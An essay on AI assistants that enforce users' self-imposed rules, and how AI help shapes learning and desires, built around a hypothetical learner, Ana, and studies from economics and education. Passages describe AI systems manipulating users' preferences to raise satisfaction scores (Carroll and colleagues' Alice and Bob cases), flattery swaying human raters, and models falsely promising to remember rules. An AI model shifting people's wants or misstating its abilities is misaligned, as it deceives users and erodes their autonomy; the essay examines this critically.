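The delay could also depend on effort. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) suggests that an AI tutor might reveal a solution once a student has been stuck for a long time. Similarly, Ana could get a finished message after trying to write her own for twenty minutes.

A binding commitment needs an exception for emergencies. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*) designed a savings account for a bank in the Philippines that locked clients' money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Clients could withdraw it early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but they had to bring a hospital bill, a death certificate or a letter from an official. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

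An assistant can look for evidence of an emergency in Ana's messages, though it can't demand a death certificate at ten at night. If a friend has written that her father is in hospital, her verb practice can wait. When the assistant can't tell whether something is urgent, it should probably believe Ana, because she misses one evening's practice if the emergency is false, while a wrong refusal could do much more harm. She could invent emergencies, but getting round her own rule by lying takes more nerve than doing it by pressing a button.

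When Ana objects, the assistant should remind her that the rule is hers, tell her how to end it, and offer the help the rule still allows. It should not lecture her or pretend that it can't write Portuguese. A long argument would be risky, since the models Kelley and Riedl tested gave in more often the longer a simulated user complained. Having ordinary software block the request would be safer than relying on the language model to keep refusing.

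The assistant also has to remember the rule. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested whether models promise to remember things or follow up when they cannot. A group of small open-weight models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses, compared with 4.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, though GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own replies. With a weaker model, Ana might make a rule at breakfast, receive a friendly promise to remember it, and find in the evening that the assistant had not applied it.

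### What binding has done for savers and phone users

The Philippine account paid no extra interest for locking up money, but 202 of the 710 people who received the offer, or 28 per cent, opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive the offer, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. The sum was small, at about $8 each, and Ashraf and colleagues accept that naming a savings goal may have helped as well as the lock. Women who were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to open an account, which we would expect if people were guarding against present bias.

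Phone limits had a lasting effect too. Over twelve weeks, people who could set them used the six most tempting kinds of app for 22 minutes a day less than people who couldn't, a difference of 16 per cent. According to Allcott and colleagues, 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and still had them in the final weeks, while about 4 per cent opted out for good. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. But they had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the researchers had helped them choose their limits, so an assistant that merely offered a rule would probably achieve less.

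Spending less time on a phone doesn't necessarily mean learning more. Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2023), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, studied an app that university students used to stay off their phones in class. The app improved their focus and attendance, but it may have led them to study less outside class. Similarly, Ana might practise in the evening and then feel entitled to skip the Portuguese novel she used to read at lunch.

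Trials of AI assistants that enforce a user's own earlier rule are hard to find, though some students would clearly like such help. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with computing students who kept using AI although they thought it harmed their learning. Several felt powerless to stop, and shame did not deter them. Many also felt they couldn't keep up with their work without AI, and a rule against using it would put those students further behind.

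In the study of optional guardrails, the students who could reveal solutions also did so for different reasons. Some wanted to check work they had finished, while others blamed a lack of self-control. A rule that blocked solutions would help the second group but hinder the first. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026) proposes that programming students write contracts for their own use of AI, but the students would have to enforce these themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes research with chess clubs, entitled "Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning", that gives a reason to doubt they would.

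### Why few people ask to be bound

Most people do not seek out commitment devices. Acland and Chow (2025), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, found that about a quarter of players used voluntary limits on their play. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observes that very few such devices have appeared on the market without the involvement of behavioural economists or their students, and uses a model to show why even people who know they have present bias may not want one.

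In the model, a person has to do an unpleasant task once. The effort costs between $0 and $40 depending on the day, with an average of $20, and each day of delay costs $5. The person's β is 0.7. Binding themselves to do the task tomorrow costs $20 on average. If they stay free, they wait for a day when the effort is fairly small and pay about $16 in total, including the cost of delay. Someone with no present bias would pay $15. Binding would therefore cost this person about $4 more than staying free, to avoid a present bias that costs them only about $1.

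Setting up the commitment also takes time or money, and hardly anyone in the model wants it at a price of $5. People who underestimate their present bias see even less need for it. Laibson concludes that free or nearly free commitment devices may still attract people.

An assistant could remove two of these obstacles. Ana can set up her rule in a sentence, and the assistant can relax it on evenings when practice would be unusually hard.

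### People who bind themselves by mistake

Some people accept commitments that do them no good. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more than the first, so the only reason to choose it was to pressure oneself to go.

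| Visits required in four weeks | Share who accepted | Estimated average loss to those who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | $7.91 |
| 12 | 49% | $18.69 |
| 16 | 32% | $10.51 |

The contracts increased attendance, with members assigned to the 12-visit incentive making about 3.5 more gym visits over the four weeks than they otherwise would have. But many who accepted a contract missed the target and lost the $80, and others put off their visits and crammed them in at the end.

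The researchers also offered contracts that paid only if members went to the gym fewer than a certain number of times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. A wish to exercise can't explain both choices, so many people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth. When the researchers told members about their past attendance and warned them that people tend to overestimate how often they go, fewer accepted the contracts to go more.

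Penalties can also be too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose a savings plan and a penalty for breaking it, and 55 per cent defaulted and lost money. This suggests that Ana's assistant should refuse her requests rather than fine her, because if a fine failed to change her behaviour, she would lose money and still be unable to write Portuguese.

Instead of making a rule, a person can choose a system that serves their interests better. Schleef's experiment with recommendation algorithms tested how well people can judge such systems. The 284 participants chose lotteries from ranked lists. For ten rounds, an algorithm ranked the lotteries by the participant's own attitude to risk. For another ten, a biased algorithm also favoured lotteries that would cost a platform less. Choices made with the biased algorithm were worth $0.70 less on average.

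Participants then received a dollar, which they could keep or spend on improving their chances of getting the algorithm they preferred for ten more rounds. Spending the whole dollar raised that chance from 50% to 100%. Since only one of those rounds could count for payment, a guarantee of the better algorithm was worth only about 35 cents more than a 50% chance of it. Nobody could expect to earn more by paying, but on average people paid 14 cents for the better algorithm. Some may have wanted to avoid the bother of searching a worse list.

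The amount people paid was almost unrelated to how much they personally gained, even though they had used both algorithms minutes before and each choice concerned a simple gamble. Ana would find it harder to compare an assistant that refuses her requests with one that grants them, because she would see the benefit of the refusals only months later.

### Whose word counts

Suppose Ana has made her rule and now, at ten in the evening, tells the assistant to ignore it. One view is that her earlier, calmer instruction better reflects what she wants. She knew what her evenings were like and made the rule because she expected this very request. If the assistant gives in whenever she asks, she can't make a rule that holds, which also limits her freedom.

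On the opposing view, the later Ana may have learned something, and refusing her is paternalism. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, defines paternalism as advancing a person's interests by restricting their freedom. Ana agreed to the restriction, but people can usually withdraw their agreement. If someone asks a friend to hide their cigarettes and a month later seriously asks for them back, the friend has no right to keep them. An earlier decision also isn't always a calmer one. Ana might have made her rule in a burst of enthusiasm at New Year, then objected to it after a month of finding out what practice involves.

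In one case, Ana is merely tired after a long day, the message is fiddly, and she wants to go to bed. She knew at breakfast that there would be evenings like this, so the assistant learns nothing new from her request and should refuse it. The charge of paternalism is weak here because she chose the restriction, it covers one kind of help, and she can remove it tomorrow.

In another case, Ana has changed her mind. Over several weeks she has realised that her friends are happy to write in English and that she would rather spend her evenings playing the cello. If the assistant keeps refusing, it is enforcing an aspiration she no longer has, so the charge of paternalism is correct and a preference-satisfying AI has no reason to continue.

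Ana might type the same words whether she is only tired or has changed her mind, and she may sincerely mean them even when she is only tired. If she can cancel the rule only from the next morning, the assistant doesn't have to work out which is true. She will probably keep the rule if she was only tired, and if she has changed her mind she will cancel it, having lost one evening. This gives the final say to Ana when she is rested, whether that is before or after the request.

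Her morning judgement can be wrong too. Arpaly's chemistry student, Emily, had good reasons to quit but ignored them whenever she deliberated. Ana might similarly renew her rule every morning out of duty while her evenings gave her good reason to drop it. The rule could therefore expire after a month. The assistant could then tell her how often she had objected to it and ask whether she wanted to renew it. If she cancels it every Tuesday and restores it every Sunday, she still has to decide whether she wants it.

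### People who never ask

Self-binding saves part of the reply, because it lets Ana's wish to learn prevail over her evening request without anyone else deciding what is good for her. But it works only if she has the wish, expects to give in, and binds herself beforehand.

Many people do not expect to give in. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the gym members had an average β of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. This makes Ana's β of 0.5 look less unusual than it did beside the typing experiment. With the gym members' figures, practice would be worth 0.55 × 16 − 10 = −1.2 to her in the evening, and she would ask for a finished message. But beforehand she would expect it to be worth 0.84 × 16 − 10 = 3.4, so she would see no need for a rule.

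Showing Ana a record of her thirty finished messages might help, but perhaps not enough. The researchers gave some gym members information that lowered their estimate of their own β from 0.86 to 0.78. If Ana believed her β was 0.78, she would still expect to practise.

Other people are content as they are. In the phone experiment, 42 per cent thought they used their phones the right amount. Allcott and colleagues add that adolescents may not yet have settled views about what is good for them in the long run, so they may have little interest in binding themselves.

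People who would never ask for a rule might still choose an organisation that has one. In his 2018 lecture, Laibson suggests that people may join organisations whose members have done well, even if they don't realise they lack self-control. Ana could enrol at a language school because its former students speak good Portuguese, and then discover that its assistant refuses to write messages.

But strict rules are hard to sell. College teachers impose deadlines, quizzes and laptop bans, but Laibson observes that most students don't welcome these measures and that colleges don't advertise them. A strict assistant would have to attract users with results that take months to appear, while its rivals offered a finished message immediately. The school's students would at least have chosen the school, whereas a company that imposed the same rule on all its users would be deciding for many of them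 that they ought to want to learn.

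## How being helped changes what people want

If Ana loses interest in learning Portuguese, she will let any rule she has made for herself lapse, and a preference-satisfying AI will have no reason to object. The defence therefore works only if people keep wanting to improve, and the help they get from AI may affect whether they do. Researchers have hardly begun to study this directly. They know more about how readily people give up once they no longer have the AI, and how much skill they have gained by then.

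### Ten minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 people in the United States, of what people do when an AI assistant is suddenly taken away. The first trial used 15 fraction problems, which got harder, from one-step sums such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step ones. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and get the answer. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Nobody's pay depended on their answers, and anyone could skip a problem by clicking a button, so Liu and colleagues count skipping as giving up.

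The second trial repeated the first with a better design. The third used reading questions from practice material for an American college entrance exam, five with the assistant and three without. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, without earlier AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
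| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the assistant solved fewer problems in all three trials, by 0.42, 0.19 and 0.42 SD. They also skipped more, by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.42 SD, although the 0.10 difference could easily be due to chance. Each trial took about 15 minutes, and they had used the assistant for roughly ten of those.

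The second trial is the most trustworthy and has the smallest effects. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers, so their group kept some members who couldn't do fractions at all. In the second, the researchers tested everyone beforehand without AI. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples, which they removed at the same time as the assistant.

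How well people did afterwards seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. In the second trial, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, 27 per cent asked for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent didn't use it. Afterwards, the people who had asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as people who had never had the assistant.

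But people chose how to use it. Those who ignored it solved 89 per cent of the problems, against 77 per cent in the comparison group, although all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand. They were probably keener or more able in some way that the easy problems didn't reveal, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so.

Skipping is also an imperfect measure of the will to persist. Liu and colleagues treat it as independent of ability, but people without the assistant had just practised on eleven or twelve problems, so they probably found the last three easier and had less reason to skip them. Someone who skips a fraction problem in a paid online study may also want to learn Portuguese as much as ever. The trials show that a little help can quickly make people less able, and probably less willing, to go on alone, but not that anyone lost an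 aspiration or that the effect lasted the rest of the day.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. The first is that once an assistant has finished a task in seconds, doing the same task alone seems to take unreasonably long. The second is that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. If the first explanation is right, each request for help makes unaided work feel harder and the next request more attractive. The trials did not measure how hard the work felt, so both explanations remain guesses.

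### Skills lost, kept and gained

Adults learning something for work can lose out in the same way. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken without AI, this group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations. The programmers with the assistant weren't clearly faster either, partly because some spent over 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to it.

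Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and found six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people kept thinking, for example by asking only about concepts or by getting code and then having it explained. Those groups averaged between 65 and 86 per cent on the quiz, and the other three between 24 and 39 per cent. With only 26 people spread over six groups, the exact figures mean little. The researchers had also told everyone to finish as fast as they could, so it was sensible to hand over the work.

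Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points people lost by asking for help. Their 124 participants ordered six objects using five clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with help available to two of the three groups, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request revealed where one object belonged but deducted 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in the other. People asked about twice as often with the smaller deduction, 6.7 times on average against 3.3. That group's speed, in correct objects per minute, later improved by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for the group with the larger deduction and 1.95 for the group without help. The statistical evidence for the differences in both requests and improvement is weak.

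Once Wu and colleagues allowed for other factors, the share of time people spent working alone before asking predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. If Ana struggles with a sentence for five minutes before asking for the verb, she may lose little. This finding too is a correlation, and people who like puzzles may both work longer before asking and improve more.

Other studies have found gains. The students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* who studied with AI still scored 0.21 SD higher a week later, without it, though chance could not quite be ruled out. They also rated the work 11 per cent more enjoyable. All the students had 35 minutes, so they had little reason to use AI to finish early, as people often do at home. The few who used the AI only to do their work for them wrote better essays at the time, but had lost that advantage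 a week later. The same paper cites research by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which people did better while they had help but showed no detectable loss or gain in skill afterwards. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly shown that AI can improve immediate performance while leaving later unaided ability unchanged or reduced, and that the result depends heavily on how people and the AI interact.

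Evidence over longer periods is mostly observational. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. If AI caused the drop, experts can lose skills too, and a fluent Ana would have to keep writing some of her own messages to stay fluent.

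*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement for most of them, but not for those linked to elite contests that forbid AI. These programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, perhaps because they know they will have to compete without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform, concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them.

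The longest experiment bearing on motivation is the chess study described by Knowledge at Wharton. More than 200 students trained for three months, and some could ask to see the best move whenever they liked. These students asked sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking every three or four moves. They improved by 30 per cent, against 64 per cent for students who received only automatic tips, and many said they enjoyed the training less. One said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button," which suggests that the student still had that wish but no longer acted on it.

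Help may therefore increase or reduce enjoyment depending on what it removes. The students writing essays were studying topics such as carbon capture because the researchers had assigned those topics, and AI explained the difficult parts. The chess players had joined a club to think about chess, and the button did the thinking for them.

### How a small difference can grow

A simple model shows what could happen if help makes unaided work harder. In the earlier sums, an evening's practice brings Ana a later benefit of 16, which her present bias halves to 8 when she has to choose. Suppose this perceived benefit stays at 8, and call the effort of an evening's practice E. She practises if

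8 − E > 0.

Now let E change with what she does, using invented amounts. Each evening of practice lowers E by 0.1, because the verbs come more easily. Each finished message raises it by 0.1, because she forgets the verbs and gets used to having messages in seconds.

If practising takes Ana 7.5 units of effort at the start, she practises, and after 30 evenings the effort has fallen to 4.5. If it takes 8.5, she asks for a finished message, and after 30 evenings the effort of practising has risen to 11.5. Her present bias and aspiration are the same in both cases, but the difference in effort has grown from 1 unit to 7.

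The Ana who started at 8.5 still plans to practise tomorrow, because from a day away the benefit of 16 outweighs an effort of 11.5. But the effort keeps rising, and after 76 finished messages it is 16.1. Practice no longer seems worth planning, so she stops making plans to practise and has none to break.

Scaffolding is help that supports a learner's own effort and is withdrawn as ability grows. Suppose the assistant offers the second Ana a verb table and quick corrections, which reduce the effort of practice by 1. On the first evening, the effort is then 7.5 instead of 8.5, so she practises. After six evenings, the effort would be 7.9 even without the scaffolding, so the assistant can withdraw it. If it did so after three evenings, the effort would be 8.2, and she would go back to asking for finished messages.

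The same help would fail if it came a month later. With the effort at 11.5, the verb table and corrections would reduce it only to 10.5, and Ana would still ask for the message. She would need help worth more than 3.5 on the first evening, and some help for 36 evenings. Early help can decide the outcome even if it is modest, because the effort is still close to 8.

Bad luck also matters more at the beginning. A week of finished messages while she has flu would raise the effort from 7.5 to 8.2 and end her practice. If she caught flu after 30 evenings of practice, the effort would rise from 4.5 to only 5.2, and she would start again when she recovered.

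Real effort would not rise or fall in a straight line forever, and the perceived benefit might also change. If Ana noticed that she was improving, practice might seem worth more than 8, and she could recover from a bad start. The model also assumes, like the earlier sums, that she learns as much from easier practice. The chess students' growing use of the button fits the upward path, but nobody has shown that real learners have a tipping point like the one at 8, or measured where it lies. If the model is right, an assistant should not wait for thirty finished messages before asking Ana whether she still wants to learn.

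### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose Ana wants to write five of her own messages a week but writes none, and this bothers her. Her assistant could help her write five. Or she could stop wanting to write any, perhaps because the assistant keeps telling her kindly that her friends love her messages as they are. Either way, what she wants would match what she does, and she would be content.

A system scored on satisfaction has no way to distinguish these outcomes if she rates her life with the assistant 9 out of 10 in both. Neither outcome would lead to complaints, cancelled subscriptions or regret. If the score also drops with each month it takes to get there, the second outcome will score higher, because losing interest in Portuguese is quicker than learning it.

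Developers could distinguish the outcomes by recording what Ana wanted at the start and testing what she can do later. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, recommend tracking gradual changes in users' skills and goals with established questionnaires, including ones on personal growth. The controlled trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks. On the invented figures above, Ana stops planning to practise after about eleven weeks, so a four-week trial would have recorded no change in her plans.

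Measuring the change would not show whether it was a bad one, since people often drop old ambitions wisely.

### Sour grapes

In *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed wishes that fade because they are hard to fulfil. The title comes from the fable of a fox who wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them, and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

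Ana's case differs because she can still practise, so she would be adapting to something that has become difficult rather than impossible. Even so, if an assistant justified writing all her messages by pointing to her lack of interest in Portuguese, it would be citing a preference that those messages had helped to produce.

Adjusting one's wants to circumstances can be sensible, as when a runner with a ruined knee takes up swimming and works at enjoying it. Elster calls it character planning when people consciously reshape their wants to suit what they can achieve, and he contrasts them with the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

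Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never satisfactorily distinguishes the fox's preference from the runner's. Both preferences have causes, so having a cause can't be the difference. Unconscious adaptation can't be either, since people also become hungry or sleepy without deciding to. Elster's most promising suggestion is that lower drives shape the fox's preference, while higher-order preferences shape the runner's. This resembles Frankfurt's account of second-order desires and has the same problems. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. It is hard to believe that she would be more autonomous if her wish to be obedient prevailed.

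Colburn proposes instead that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox can't believe that the grapes are sour while accepting that he believes it only because they are out of reach. The runner, however, can say openly that he swims because of his knee.

Ana could use this as a test. The assistant might show her that she has written fewer and fewer of her own messages, and that she began to call Portuguese a waste of time soon after she stopped. If she replies that this is true and that she is glad to have the evenings free, the influence is no longer hidden. If the explanation disturbs her and the old wish returns, her indifference was probably sour grapes. The test works only if someone tells her, and scoring an assistant on satisfaction does little to encourage it to do so.

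### A pill for easier desires

Philosophers have considered using a pill to change what people want more quickly. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* discusses a case from Dale Dorsey in which Faith, an admired air force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests or a pill that makes her want to be a pilot instead. Either choice would give her a long career doing what she wants at the time.

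If having satisfied desires is all that is good for Faith, then, other things being equal, she has as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut. Once we count the risk and effort of the tests, the pill looks better. A theory based on what she would want now if she could foresee both lives can avoid this result, because she now wants to go into space.

Richard Arneson's version of the pill, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, involves a bigger sacrifice. It would make a happily married philosopher lose interest in his spouse, his friends, his work and mountain biking, and want only to read about science, but he would be more satisfied over his lifetime. John Rawls objected that a theory which recommends such exchanges treats people as "bare persons", ready to abandon any loyalty for a life with more satisfaction.

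Defenders of the pill can answer that people are often wrong about what is good for them. A smoker who ignores his future illness is wrong, and the philosopher might be too. But the smoker neglects desires he will have anyway, such as the desire to breathe easily. The philosopher will have a passion for reading only if he takes the pill, so if he doesn't take it, he neglects no desire he has or ever will have.

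Parfit's addict also gained desires only so that they could be satisfied. One reply to all these cases is that it is good to satisfy the desires people already have, but not good in itself to give them new desires and satisfy those. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* attributes a view of this kind to Brian Barry, who thought it answered Rawls. On this view, the assistant does no good merely by replacing Ana's wish to be fluent with a taste for finished messages and satisfying that.

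The view is awkward for anyone who values growth, because people who grow acquire new desires. Once fluent, Ana might love Portuguese novels that she has never heard of today. If satisfying newly created desires adds nothing, her enjoyment of those novels adds nothing, and the case for learning rests on the wish she already has. Defenders of the reply would like to count the desires that come with learning but not those that come with the pill. To do that, they have to explain what makes one kind of change better than the other, which they can't do by counting satisfied desires.

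### Assistants that influence their own judges

An AI can change what people want without intending to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food anyway. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, which would have horrified her earlier self.

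Engineers usually treat the reward function that represents a person's wants as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. They illustrate the danger with an example in which a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but watching it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in has a total of zero after two videos and a positive total after three.

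Carroll and colleagues prove that when a person can change once and can't change back, a system that adds up ratings over a long enough period will always bring the change about if the changed person would give higher ratings on average. Making the system short-sighted would remove its reason to invest in slow influence, but it would also make the system ignore slow harm. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks at once and loses users' trust only later.

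### Whose preferences should count

The developers of Ana's assistant therefore have to decide which of her preferences it should serve. Suppose keen Ana rates a month of coaching at 5 and a month of finished messages at 2. A month of finished messages turns her into contented Ana, who rates coaching at 1 and finished messages at 9. Both rate a month without an assistant at 3. The table shows what Ana would get over a year under four of the rules that Carroll and colleagues compare.

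| Whose ratings count | Coaching | Finished messages | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at the start | 12 × 5 = 60 | 12 × 2 = 24 | Coaches her |
| Ana as she is each month | 12 × 5 = 60 | 2 + 11 × 9 = 101 | Writes her messages |
| Ana at the end | 12 × 5 = 60 | 12 × 9 = 108 | Writes her messages |
| Every Ana she might become | Contented Ana objects | Keen Ana objects | Nothing |

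Following Ana's earlier preferences gives the answer that defenders of the reply want, but only because she started out keen to learn. If she had started out content with finished messages, the same rule would have kept supplying them even if she later longed to learn. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences and so encourages his unhealthy ways of thinking. They also adapt a case from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. Serving his earlier preferences means pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

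Relying on the later self has some appeal because people often become wiser. Many adults are grateful for piano lessons they resented as children. But this rule gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate people, since only the person it has produced judges it. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this rule, because people rate a reply after reading it, when flattery or false confidence may already have swayed them. Counting Ana's view in each month separately helps a little, since her objection while she is keen lowers the total, but the eleven months in which she is content easily outweigh it.

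Requiring every possible Ana to agree prevents manipulation, but it also prevents most help. The assistant may act only if keen Ana and contented Ana would both prefer the result to having no assistant. On these figures, no action meets this condition, so the assistant leaves her alone.

Another rule would let the assistant change what Ana wants only in ways she would approve in advance. She would approve of coming to enjoy practice but not of losing interest in the language, so the rule allows the first way of closing the gap and forbids the second. It also lets her plan her own character, as the runner does. Of the rules considered here, it fits the reply best.

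One difficulty is that Ana can't wisely approve a change before she knows what it would be like, and many good changes are ones she would not have approved beforehand. At twenty she might refuse to become someone who cares more about her garden than her career, yet at fifty be glad that she changed. The assistant could describe the change to her first, but its description would influence her answer.

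The rule must also leave Ana free to change her mind by herself. If she gives up Portuguese because she has fallen in love with the cello, what she wanted last year should not bind her. The rule should therefore cover only changes that the assistant causes, and identifying those requires knowing how she would have changed without it. Although one finished message has almost no effect, three hundred may change her a good deal, and so may her job, her friends and her age.

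Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule will work everywhere, but they point out that people help friends through changes in preference without such a rule. A friend who had heard Ana talk about Portuguese for a year would probably notice when she stopped, and ask why. That friend would remember Ana from before she had an assistant. But if a child has had an assistant since learning to write, nobody will know what the child would have wanted without it.

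## Whether growth can be provided on request

The last premise of the reply is that Ana will really develop if she keeps wanting to learn and her assistant recognises the wish and acts on it every evening. Trials of AI tutors suggest that a system can teach a set subject such as school mathematics, where someone has decided in advance what the students should be able to do by the end. People who want to grow often can't name such a goal, and an assistant that takes its instructions from them may not know it either.

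### Wanting something one does not yet understand

The philosopher Agnes Callard wrote *Aspiration* (2018) about how people come to care about things they don't yet care about. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she gives the example of someone who takes a class to appreciate a certain kind of music more. The value of the music would be a good reason to take the class, but the student can't see that value yet and is taking the class to learn to see it.

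Callard says such people act on "proleptic" reasons, which stand in for better reasons they expect to have later. The student might go because people she admires love the music, or promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony. She knows these aren't the right reasons to listen to music, but Callard thinks it is still rational for her to act on them.

Much of what Ana wants is easier to specify. She knows roughly what it is like to write a message without help, because she does it in English, and a test could show whether she can do it in Portuguese. But suppose she also wants to become someone who loves Portuguese poetry. She has read a few poems and found them pleasant but dull. A good teacher would eventually give her a poem she disliked, but an assistant that takes her wish as its instruction has only her present idea of poetry to work from. It might choose short, sad poems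 about the sea because she likes songs of that kind, and she would get more of what she already enjoys.

Callard's paper *Proleptic Reasons* gives grounds for doubting that it would help for the assistant to work out what Ana would want on reflection. Philosophers known as internalists hold that people have reason to do whatever they would arrive at by reasoning correctly from their current desires. Callard replies that such reasoning won't lead someone to value something new, because learning to do so can't be a way of satisfying existing values. If Callard is right, an assistant that extrapolates from what Ana cares about today will leave out the poetry.

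A defender might answer that a reflective preference is also an informed one, and that a fully informed Ana would know what it is like to love these poems. But she may be able to learn that only by coming to love them. The assistant would then have to consult an Ana who had already changed, and she could change in many ways. She might come to love poetry or football commentary, and she would be glad of whichever she came to love.

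A better defence is that a wish can leave some choices to others. Ana can ask for help in finding out what other people see in the poems, and let someone who knows poetry choose which ones she reads. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, Callard calls aspirants "characteristically needy people", who look for teachers and coaches because they can see that their own idea of what is valuable falls short. An assistant that chose the poems well would be doing what Ana asked. She would have chosen the teacher according to her own preference, but the teacher's judgement would decide what she learned. An assistant trained on ratings would tend to choose whatever she would rate highly tonight.

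Ana could not hand the choice to the assistant once and for all, either. According to *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard rejects the idea that people decide once to change and the change then happens by itself. After a month Ana might want to read the poems aloud, which had never occurred to her. The assistant would have to treat her original request as provisional and keep asking her about it as she came to understand it better.

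### Growth that comes from aiming at something else

Some kinds of growth may be impossible to achieve by trying. In *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, another chapter of the book that discusses the fox and the grapes, Elster describes mental and social states that come about only through actions people take for other reasons. Trying to bring about such a state prevents it. One of his examples is spontaneity, because someone who is trying to be spontaneous is not acting spontaneously.

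Most skills, by contrast, respond to direct effort. Ana can set out to learn the subjunctive, do exercises on it and succeed. Direct effort can also change some character traits. A disorganised person can decide to become more organised, buy a diary and write things down in it.

Elster's point applies better to the ease with which a fluent speaker jokes. If Ana watches herself for signs of ease, she will be stiff. She is more likely to relax when she badly wants to tell a friend what happened at work. Modesty is similar, because a person who keeps checking how modest they have become is thinking about themselves again. Most of the students in Ackerman's survey who wanted to change hoped to gain confidence, which lies somewhere in between. People can practise speaking up in meetings, but lasting confidence usually comes from having done difficult things for some other purpose.

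Another person, or an assistant, can still help. An insomniac can't fall asleep by trying, but a friend can read to them. Ana's assistant might tell her about a Portuguese choir that is short of altos. She would go for the singing, argue with the others about where to breathe, and find some weeks later that she had stopped translating in her head. This works best if she isn't thinking about her progress, so the assistant would have some reason not to mention its purpose. It could avoid deceiving her by explaining the idea once, at the start, and not bringing it up again. Asking her after every rehearsal how spontaneous she had felt would make her less spontaneous.

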